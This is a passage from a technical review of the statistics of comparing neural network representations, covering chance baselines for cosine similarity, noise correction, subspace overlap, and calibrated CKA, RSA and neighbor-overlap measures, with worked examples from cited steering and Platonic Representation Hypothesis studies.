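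The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies in the other's direction, here 23%. Cosine does not depend on length, so two changes can have a cosine of 1 even if one is ten times as long as the other. Papers should therefore report the lengths too.

Papers use the name "cosine similarity" for three comparisons with different chance values:

| Vectors compared | Question | Value by chance |
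|---|---|---|
| Two raw means | Are the activations alike overall? | Often far above 0 |
| Two difference-of-means directions | Do two changes point the same way? | About 0, or about 0.5 if they share a control condition |
| Each pair's difference and the average difference | Is the change consistent across inputs? | About 1/√n for n pairs |

### Why raw means look alike

Activation vectors at a given layer usually share a large component, whatever the input. Suppose the means of two conditions are (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, although they deviate from their common center, (10, 0, 0), in opposite directions.

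Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, used a classifier that turns speech recordings into vectors and found a cosine of 0.713 between unrelated recordings. For that classifier, a cosine of 0.75 would be only slightly above chance.

A shared component can also grow over time. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, trained a tiny language model on English and then on Finnish. They compared its vectors for Finnish sentences with those from the English-only version. In the second layer, the average cosine rose from 0.70 to 0.81 between the first and second pass through the Finnish data. They concede that the activations may simply have become more concentrated in shared directions. They did not compare unrelated sentences, which would have tested this.

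The usual remedy is to center the vectors by subtracting the overall mean from each one before computing cosines. Centering also changes the cosine expected by chance. With two equally weighted conditions, the centered means are always exact opposites, so their cosine is −1 regardless of the data. With five conditions whose centered means have similar lengths, the cosines between pairs of means average about −0.25.

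Difference-of-means directions don't need centering, because the subtraction cancels the component common to all conditions. But two directions computed with the same control share a new component, which comes from the control mean. If the means of conditions A and B and the control C are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from C to A and from C to B are then 60° apart, so their cosine is 0.5 even though A and B are no closer to each other than to C. Three equally large random samples from one distribution also give a cosine close to 0.5 when there are many dimensions. Using separate control inputs for A and B removes the part of this similarity caused by sampling, but not the part caused by the control condition's true mean.

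### The choice of coordinates

Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling the activation space does not change the cosine between two differences. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that stretching some directions more than others can change it. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If we triple the first coordinate, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8.

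A single large coordinate can dominate the cosine between two difference vectors. Suppose the vectors have 400 coordinates, one of which is 20 in both, while the other 399 are independently 1 or −1 at random. The cosine is about 400/799 = 0.50, although the vectors are unrelated in all but one coordinate. Recalculating the cosine without the few largest coordinates is a useful way to check whether it depends on them.

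Whitening is a more thorough correction. It rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, and the cosine becomes

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}}$$

Σ is the covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis distance, and is just as hard to estimate here. If two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, an increase in only the first and an increase in only the second have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a whitened cosine of −0.8.

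At the model's output, its predictions don't determine which geometry is correct. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation vector λ and a stored vector γ for that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we can multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A, and λ by the inverse of its transpose, without changing the predictions:

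$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top\gamma$$

The angles between token vectors do change, so the predictions alone can't tell us whether two of them are "really" perpendicular.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose replacing the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, which makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as a word's language and the gender of the person it describes can. They estimate the causal inner product by whitening with the covariance of the token vectors.

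Unrelated directions also tend to be perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same orthogonality practically everywhere, "even at places they should not." Yao and colleagues cite the related objection that whitening can produce this orthogonality. In an extreme case, if we center 100 linearly independent vectors in a 5,120-dimensional space and whiten them with their own covariance, every pair has a cosine of −1/99, whatever the vectors represent. The effect is weaker for a vocabulary because it has far more tokens than dimensions. But if concepts are perpendicular after whitening, we still need to compare them with arbitrary word groups whitened in the same way.

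The cosine between a difference-of-means direction and the weights of a linear classifier depends on the choice of coordinates, so it is meaningful only relative to a stated choice. If we triple the first coordinate, the change (1, 1) becomes (3, 1), but classifier weights of (1, 1) must become (1/3, 1) to give the same outputs. Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, although the model and the classifier behave as before. Any combined score that contains a cosine, such as the Geometric Fragility Score, has the same limitation.

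Yao and colleagues add that it matters where in the network a researcher measures. An attention head selects which tokens to draw on by taking dot products between query and key vectors. Stretching the keys and shrinking the queries to compensate can change the cosine between two keys without changing the model's function. This rescaling does not affect the residual stream, so cosines there do not have this particular problem.

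### How close to zero are random directions?

Take any fixed direction and rotate the coordinate system so that it becomes the first axis. Its cosine with a random unit vector v is then just v's first coordinate. The d squared coordinates of v add up to 1 and are all alike on average, so each averages 1/d. The first coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is zero. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

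$$\text{SD}(\cos) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small and 0.014 in 5,120 dimensions. In 5,120 dimensions, 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.027 and 0.027 with the fixed one, and a cosine of 0.1 is about seven standard deviations from zero.

That baseline is usually too easy to beat, for the same reason as the uniform baseline for feature overlap. Unrelated changes in a real network are not spread evenly over all dimensions. If their variances along the principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them) are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$, the number that matters is the effective dimension:

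$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The typical chance cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. If nearly all the variance is spread evenly over eight directions, it is 0.35, not 0.014.

### Three kinds of random direction

The choice of random directions can change a study's conclusion. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change its output. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B with a difference-of-means direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They also tried 960 other directions, 320 from each of three families. They scaled every direction so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

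| Family | Construction | SD of cosine with the real direction | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more | Effect at least as large as the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random in all 5,120 dimensions | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Top components | Random within the eight main principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomized | The original pairs, each reversed with probability one half before averaging | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

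The isotropic spread matches the formula's prediction. For the top components, the spread would be 1/√8 = 0.354 if the real direction lay wholly within those eight dimensions. The measured spread is 0.338, and the square of its ratio to 0.354 implies that about 91% of the real direction's squared length lies in those eight components.

The sign-randomized spread needs its own derivation. Let $d_i$ be the difference within pair i, u the direction of the average difference, and $p_i = d_i^\top u$ the part of that difference along u. Reversing each pair at random and averaging gives a vector whose component along u has mean zero and standard deviation $\text{rms}(p_i)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the square root of the average square. The vector's own length is about $\text{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)/\sqrt{n}$, because the random signs make the cross terms between pairs cancel on average. The cosine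 is the ratio of the component to the length, and √n cancels:

$$\text{SD}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\text{rms}(p_i)}{\text{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

For the tested direction, A predicts 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Squaring 0.606 gives 0.37, which means that 37% of the squared length of the pair differences lies along their average direction. Adding more pairs would not reduce the spread. In 21 combinations of model, dataset and layer, Luo and colleagues found spreads of 0.44 to 0.92, all far above the isotropic value.

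The real direction beat every isotropic direction, so we can reject the idea that any disturbance of this strength would work as well. It also beat the top components, which rules out the idea that typical mixtures of the network's main directions of variation would work as well.

The sign-randomized comparison tests whether it matters which member of each pair has which label. The real direction failed this test, with a corrected p-value of 0.016 against a preset threshold of 0.01. But the four random draws with larger effects had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real direction, so the failure is not evidence that unrelated directions work equally well.

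The problem gets worse as the pairs agree more. If every pair had the same difference, A would be 1, and almost every sign-randomized direction would be either the real direction or its exact opposite. About half would match the real effect, so the p-value could not fall much below 0.5. This happens because rescaling the directions discards the size of the average difference, which shrinks when signs are mixed. An ordinary sign-flip test compares that size, so it avoids the problem.

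Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value. Both can be computed from the stored activations without rerunning the model.

### How noise lowers a cosine

A difference of means computed from a finite sample is the true difference δ plus noise. With $n_1$ and $n_0$ independent inputs, the expected squared length of the noise is

$$N = T\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)$$

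where T is the total variance within a condition, added up over all coordinates. Noise from two separate samples is unrelated, so it adds to the length of both vectors but on average adds nothing to their dot product. Two independent estimates of the same direction therefore have a cosine of about

$$r = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2+N}$$

With 5,120 independent coordinates of variance 1, T is 5,120. If the true difference has length 10 and each condition has 50 inputs, N is 205 and r is 0.33. With 500 inputs per condition, r is 0.83, and with 5,000 it is 0.98. A cosine of 0.33 between two directions measured with 50 inputs per condition could therefore mean that the true directions are the same and the measurements are noisy.

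Researchers can estimate the split-half reliability, r, by randomly splitting the inputs in half, computing the direction from each half and taking the cosine between the two directions. This r applies to directions computed from half the data, and the reliability for the full data is about 2r/(1 + r). The split has to keep each unit of analysis whole, so all answers to one question belong in the same half.

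If two directions have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, we can estimate what their cosine would be without noise:

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

The formula comes from Charles Spearman's correction for correlations. It requires independent noise in the two directions and reliabilities that refer to the same amount of data as the observed cosine. It can give values above 1 and is unstable when the reliabilities are low, so papers should report the uncorrected cosine too.

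A common way to check a direction's reliability is to compare the direction from a subset of the data with the direction from the full dataset. This overstates reliability because the two directions share some of the same noise. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared directions from subsets of up to 150 pairs with the direction from all 500. For most of the 36 datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9. But because the 100 pairs were among the 500, the expected cosine would be √(100/500) = 0.45 even if there were no real direction. When the true direction is strong enough for this comparison to give 0.9, directions from two non-overlapping sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.76.

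### Are "angry" and "surprised" the same direction?

Kuli's study of the speech model Moshi shows why reliability matters. For each of four emotions, Kuli computed a difference-of-means direction relative to neutral speech, using 800 recordings of each emotion by ten speakers. To see how similar two emotions could be expected to look, Kuli built directions from five speakers and compared them with directions from the other five.

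At layer 24, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across speakers and 0.60 with surprise. The happy direction had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Angry was nearly as similar to surprise as it was to itself across speakers, so a cosine of 0.60 is not good evidence that angry and surprise are clearly different.

If surprise is as reliable as angry, the corrected cosine is 0.60/0.65 = 0.92, well above the 0.5 that subtracting the same neutral condition could produce on its own. Sad is distinct from the other emotions, since its cosine with itself is 0.58 higher than with any of them.

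The small gaps, of 0.01 to 0.05, are less certain. Ten speakers can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and averaging over many of these splits would show whether the gaps are stable.

Kuli's cosines between emotions were about a third lower when the two directions came from separate groups of speakers than when both came from all ten. Kuli attributes the drop to the directions no longer sharing voices, but some of it must come from having half as many speakers. By the formula above, a reliability of 0.65 with half the speakers corresponds to 0.79 with all of them. The added noise alone would then lower the angry–surprise cosine from about 0.73 to 0.60, roughly half of the drop.

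Steering gave similar results. When Moshi was steered toward "angry", a classifier gave its speech an average probability of 0.33 for happy and only 0.18 for angry. Steering toward "surprise" gave 0.46 for happy and 0.14 for surprise, while steering toward "sad" gave 0.65 for sad. The cosines explain why the three emotions are hard to separate, but not why the speech sounds happy. That may be partly due to how the model produces sound. When Kuli passed real recordings through Moshi's output stage, happy speech kept 85% of its happy score, but angry speech kept only 40% of its angry score.

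Removing half of the component that the emotion directions share raised the angry score from 0.18 to 0.29, but removing all of it lowered the score to 0.02. The shared component, though partly a nuisance, therefore also carried much of what made the speech sound angry.

### Comparing subspaces

Some changes, such as adopting a persona, may involve several directions that together span a small subspace. To compare two k-dimensional subspaces, let the columns of U be k perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first, and let the columns of V be k perpendicular unit vectors spanning the second. The singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The first principal angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains when the new direction in each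 subspace must be perpendicular to those already chosen there.

Normalized overlap averages the squared cosines:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2}{k}$$

The last numerator is the sum of the squares of all k² entries of $U^\top V$. For random subspaces, each entry is the cosine between two random directions, and its square averages 1/d. The expected overlap is therefore k²/d divided by k, or k/d. A floor and a wall in three-dimensional space share one line, so their principal angles are 0° and 90° and their overlap is 0.5. The chance value is higher, at 2/3, because any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line.

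Nadaf used this measure to ask whether the contrast between a reckless and a cautious speaker changes the model in the same way across four subject areas. Each area gave a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The average overlap between areas was 0.513, about 657 times the 0.00078 expected by chance. This comparison rules out only unrelated random subspaces.

Contrasts in writing style overlapped even more across the same areas, at 0.801. Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way whatever the subject, so high overlap between areas is not specific to personas. Nadaf then checked whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. Their overlap was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. Each subspace had eight dimensions, and the overlap expected by chance was 0.0016. Noise lowers overlaps just as it lowers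 cosines, so the true share outside may be somewhat smaller than 82%.

An overlap is a squared quantity, so it is not directly comparable to a cosine. An overlap of 0.513 corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.72, and an overlap of 0.182 corresponds to 0.43.

### Does alignment predict behavior?

Braun used 36 datasets, each testing a behavior of Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small immediate reward. For each dataset, Braun calculated the cosine between each of 250 pair differences and their average. Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer inputs in datasets with a higher average cosine.

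These cosines tend to be positive even when the differences are unrelated, because each pair contributes to the average it is compared with. With 250 unrelated differences of equal length, the expected cosine is 1/√250, or about 0.06. With ten, it is about 0.32. Leaving each pair out of its own average removes this bias. The bias can't explain Braun's finding, since every dataset had the same number of pairs.

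Agreement between separately built directions is a poorer guide to whether steering will work. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and tried to steer them to mention the cue in their written reasoning. For Qwen-3.5 9B, they built one direction from each of three question sets and one from all three combined. The cosines between these directions were 0.30 to 0.64, far above the spread of about 0.02 expected by chance. Yet steering had almost no effect on two of the question sets. On the third, it raised the rate of mentioning the cue by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.

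In Gemma-3 12B, where steering worked, the directions from two question sets (GPQA and MMLU) had a cosine of 0.78. Steering with each on its own questions raised the rate by 6 points on GPQA and 26 on MMLU. The effect of steering depended more on the questions than on the source of the direction. When Nguyen and colleagues applied directions built for one type of cue to another, the effect had a correlation of 0.87 with the usual effect for the new cue and 0.11 with the usual effect for the original one. Using the same test items for both measurements partly inflated the first correlation. With separate halves of the items it was 0.41, and after correction for unreliability it was consistent with 1, though very imprecise.

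Two directions can also both be effective without being aligned. Nguyen and colleagues compared difference-of-means directions with directions found by optimizing the model's output. On GPQA, the cosines between the two kinds were at most 0.04 in absolute value. On MMLU, both kinds raised the rate in Gemma-3 12B by 24 to 28 points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cosines and the large effects come from different question sets.

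Both mismatches have a simple geometric explanation. Suppose a behavior depends only on the sum of the first two of three coordinates. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) increase it equally, although they are perpendicular. The directions (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 1) have a cosine of 0.58, but neither affects the behavior. The effect of a small change depends on the angle between its direction and the direction to which the behavior responds.

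A cosine is more informative when one of the two directions is already known to work. In the sycophancy experiment, the rank correlation between a sign-randomized direction's effect and its cosine with the real direction was 0.94. Averages over all three families were:

| Cosine with the real direction | Effect, as a share of the real direction's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
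| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

As a direction's cosine with the real one increases, its steering effect rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a direction more than 70° away can produce nearly three-quarters of the real direction's effect. Perpendicular directions also have some effect. These averages mix families that differ in more than their cosines, and they come from one behavior at one layer of one model. Still, they suggest that a strong steering effect is weak evidence that a researcher has found the one correct direction for a concept.

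## How similar are two whole representation spaces?

Two independently trained models don't share coordinates or an SAE dictionary, and their activation vectors may differ in width. Whole-space measures avoid these problems by comparing how each model arranges the same inputs. They are also useful for questions about geometry within one model, such as whether fine-tuning changed which texts lie close together.

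Whole-space similarity measures are poorly suited to detecting a uniform shift. If an instruction adds the same vector to the activations for every input, the difference of means can be very large, but the inputs keep the same arrangement relative to one another, so most of these measures give a perfect score.

### Four measures

Each measure starts from two matrices, X and Y, with one row for each of the same n inputs. X has $d_x$ columns and Y has $d_y$. Subtracting each column's mean centers both sets of points at zero.

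Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate of X and one coordinate of Y, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of all entries. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. The result also equals the cosine between two n × n tables, one for each space, that hold the dot products between every pair of inputs. Both tables are n × n whatever the widths of the spaces, so the widths don't have to match.

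Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two inputs in each space, then takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA} = \rho_{\text{rank}}\big(\{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\}_{i<j},\ \{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\}_{i<j}\big)$$

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. With 1,024 inputs there are 523,776 distances, but they aren't independent, because each input contributes to 1,023 of them. The usual p-value for a correlation assumes the distances are independent, so it is far too small. Shuffling the inputs of one model and recomputing the correlation many times gives a valid p-value.

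Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining mismatch:

$$d_P = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F, \qquad d_P^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\sum_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ are the singular values of $X^\top Y$. A value of zero means a perfect fit. If the matrices have different widths, the researcher can pad the narrower one with zeros. Scaling both matrices so that $\lVert X\rVert_F=\lVert Y\rVert_F=1$ makes the sum of the $s_i$ a similarity between 0 and 1.

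Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap finds the k nearest neighbors of each input in each space, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the share they have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

### What each measure treats as the same

Suppose four inputs lie at the corners of a rectangle, (±2, ±1), in the first space. In the second space, the second coordinate is four times as large, so the corners are at (±2, ±4). The diagonal entries are then 16 and 4 for $X^\top X$, 16 and 64 for $Y^\top Y$, and 16 and 16 for $X^\top Y$, with zeros elsewhere. CKA is 512/1088 ≈ 0.47.

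The other measures give values ranging from 0 to 1 for the same two clouds. The table includes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each space, along which the inputs' projections correlate most strongly. CCA then averages those correlations. The entries assume centered clouds and Euclidean distance.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Score for the stretched rectangle |
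|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0.47 |
| RSA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0.50 |
| Procrustes | Unchanged | Changes, unless both clouds are first scaled to one size | Changes | 0.80 (scaled) |
| Neighbor overlap | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | 0 (k = 1) |
| CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1 |

Neighbor overlap is 0 because stretching turns the rectangle's short sides into its long ones, so every corner gets a new nearest neighbor. RSA and neighbor overlap use only the order of the distances, so they are also unchanged by any distortion that preserves that order, while CKA and Procrustes can change. Rotating the space can change one common version of RSA, because it uses correlation distance, which subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates from that vector.

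The choice of measure is part of the hypothesis, because "these two models represent the inputs in the same way" has no definite meaning until the researcher decides which differences to ignore. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to ignore invertible linear maps. Some researchers would, because the next layer of a network could undo any such map. Others object that training is sensitive to these maps, and that the comparison becomes uninformative when there are more dimensions than inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can nearly always turn one cloud of points exactly into the other, even if the models have nothing in common.

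*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on this choice, using an experiment on pairs of linear autoencoders. In these networks, an invertible change to the hidden layer has no effect on the output if the decoder compensates. After plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs agreed within a preset tolerance on CKA or on neighbors, at any finite sample size. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. Given enough data, the two autoencoders in a pair learn nearly the same representation up to an invertible linear map with either kind of training, but they do so up to rotation only with weight decay.

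Ignoring rotations can also be wrong. If each axis has its own meaning, as in a vector of SAE feature activations, a rotated copy is a different representation.

### Large directions dominate CKA

CKA and Procrustes distance both depend on the singular values $s_i$, but *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA sums their squares while Procrustes sums the values themselves. If one shared direction has a singular value of 10 and ten others have 1 each, the large direction supplies 91% of CKA's numerator but only half of the Procrustes sum. A CKA close to 1 implies a good Procrustes fit, but at lower values the two measures can rank models differently.

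*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models with language models that read captions of the same images. It used the similarity between two vision models as a ceiling. The vision–language pairs reached 83% to 92% of that ceiling on CKA but only 51% to 58% on RSA. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, and the models' representations matched well along those three. RSA also reflects the finer ordering of distances, which matched much less.

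### Comparing two prompts through a third model

Whole-space measures can also compare prompt conditions. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave Qwen3-32B captions of images or sounds, with an instruction to imagine seeing the scene, an instruction to imagine hearing it, or neither. They averaged the model's activations over the next 128 tokens it generated. They then measured neighbor overlap with a vision model given the images and an audio model given the sounds.

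The "see" instruction raised the overlap with the vision model and lowered it with the audio model, and "hear" did the opposite. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the overlap with the vision model, so visual vocabulary alone does not explain the result. Without the generated text, the instructions lowered the overlap instead of raising it. The effect therefore depends on the text the model generates and is not an immediate change in how the model represents the caption.

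The error bars come from a bootstrap over inputs, which can inflate this measure. If the neighbor search is repeated on each resample, an input's duplicates are its nearest neighbors in both spaces. Each input has about one duplicate on average, which can add nearly 0.1 to the overlap when k is 10. Drawing subsets without replacement avoids the duplicates.

### The Aristotelian study

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network learns from text and another from images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that much of the apparent convergence came from two properties of the measurements.

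The first is width. Take two independent representations whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Because of sampling noise, each entry of their cross-covariance matrix has an average square of 1/(n − 1) instead of zero. The matrix has $d_x d_y$ entries, so

$$E\left\lVert \frac{X^\top Y}{n-1}\right\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

CKA's denominator does not remove the similarity that unrelated representations show by chance. With many more inputs than dimensions, this chance CKA is about $\sqrt{d_x d_y}/(n-1)$. That approximation does not hold for 1,024 inputs and equal widths of 768 or 4,096 dimensions, where chance CKA is about 0.43 and 0.80 respectively.

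Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than their width allows, so their chance CKA is lower. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the exact average CKA over all shufflings of the inputs. It uses the effective dimension of the measured activations in place of each width. When both models have an effective dimension of 50, chance CKA with 1,024 inputs is 0.05. A debiased version of CKA averages zero by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs.

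Width inflates CKA for related representations too. In one construction by Gröger and colleagues, the true CKA can be 0.25 while the measured value approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed.

The baseline for neighbor overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, by the same reasoning as for random feature sets. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is 0.0098.

The second property is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 layer pairs, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. The maximum tends to rise with the number of noisy scores, so deeper models look more alike. Similarity between neighboring layers weakens this effect without removing it.

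The proposed remedy repeats the whole analysis on shuffled data:

1. Compute the similarity for every layer pair and keep the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all of its layers, so that images no longer match their captions. Recompute every layer pair and keep the new maximum.
3. Repeat at least 200 times. The threshold τ is the value that only 5% of the maxima exceed, counting the original one among them.
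4. Report the calibrated score:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

Calibration can change which pair of models looks more alike. A narrow pair with s = 0.50 and τ = 0.30 scores 0.29 after calibration, while a wide pair with s = 0.60 and τ = 0.45 scores 0.27. Taking the maximum within each shuffle applies the general maximum-statistic correction for searches.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each measure, they correlated the language model's capability with its similarity to the vision models. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of pairs.

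| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods but not on a shared global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one because models with the same global geometry also have the same neighborhoods.

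The tendency for global similarity to increase with capability mostly disappeared, but all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

Gröger and colleagues also report that models agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how close they are. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a version of CKA that gives weight only to extremely close inputs. With that weighting, nearly every input counts as unlike every other, so raw scores are close to 1 for any two models and calibration can detect little.

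The study acknowledges that it can report whether there is evidence of convergence but can't prove or disprove it, because similarity has no true scale to check against. It also notes that the shuffling assumes inputs are interchangeable, so grouped inputs, such as several captions of one image, need shuffles that preserve the groups.

### How local is "local", and is the global trend gone?

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, a fairly broad neighborhood. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool to 15 million inputs and kept k at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but two models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools. With k set to 1% of the pool, the vision–language overlap was stable. The vision and language representations seem to match on broad categories,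 such as which images show cars, but much less on which cars are most alike. Overlaps from pools of different sizes are comparable only if k is the same share of each pool.

Wu and Khosla (2026) found something similar among 16 language models in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They computed RSA with weights that select nearby inputs, and it was about 0.10 when neighborhoods covered 0.5% of the sentences, 0.31 at 20%, and 0.53 over all pairs. Some of the drop in smaller neighborhoods is expected, because correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range of distances. The finding does not contradict the Aristotelian result, which concerns how agreement changes with capability, not whether it is higher locally or globally.

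Shi and colleagues challenge the other half of the conclusion. The threshold for a maximum over layers depends on the layer pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest actual score. Suppose the best-matching layers have a CKA of 0.40 and a chance score of 0.01, but another layer pair has a chance score of 0.29. The threshold is then about 0.29, which gives a calibrated score of 0.15. Calibrating the best match against its own chance score would give 0.39. If larger models have some layers of very high effective dimension, calibration with the shared threshold can erase a real trend.

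They tested four families of language models. Calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1 and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance at the middle or end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for a significant trend.

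Calibration barely affected the trend in debiased CKA within these families, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that calibration removed it. They pooled models from different families, which may explain the difference. Preprocessing can also change the results, even for neighbor overlap. In BLOOMZ at middle depth, the correlation between neighbor overlap and model size was 0.84 when the researchers clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to length one, and −0.92 when they only scaled the vectors.

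The CKA trend therefore does disappear under one protocol, but this is not yet good evidence that global geometry has stopped converging. The neighborhood trend is better supported, if "local" means the nearest 1% or so.

### Is one measure best?

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Since nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, they built six tests with a plausible right answer. Two checked whether models with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three checked whether a measure could tell apart groups of models trained with different amounts of label noise, misleading shortcuts or data augmentation. The last checked whether similarity fell as the distance between layers grew.

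No measure performed best in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. A rarely used measure, the Jaccard index between sets of nearest neighbors, ranked first for vision.

A measure that ranks first for language models can still fail to track differences in accuracy. For BERT, an older language model, on movie-review sentiment, CKA correlated 0.96 with layer distance but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. Small choices in how a measure is defined also mattered. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale the clouds to the same size, but the scaled version scored 0.49 at separating BERT models by label noise and the unscaled one scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

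All the networks in the *ReSi* benchmark are classifiers, and the largest language model has 1.7 billion parameters. Except in the layer-distance test, the benchmark uses only final-layer representations. Later work has not found a measure that is best overall. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well measures separate families of models and ranked RSA first, although RSA had not stood out in *ReSi*. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) ran new measures on the same benchmark and still calls performance "very task-dependent". A sensible approach is to pick the measure whose invariances fit the claim, then check it on a case from the same domain where the answer is known.

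### CKA does not test a mapping

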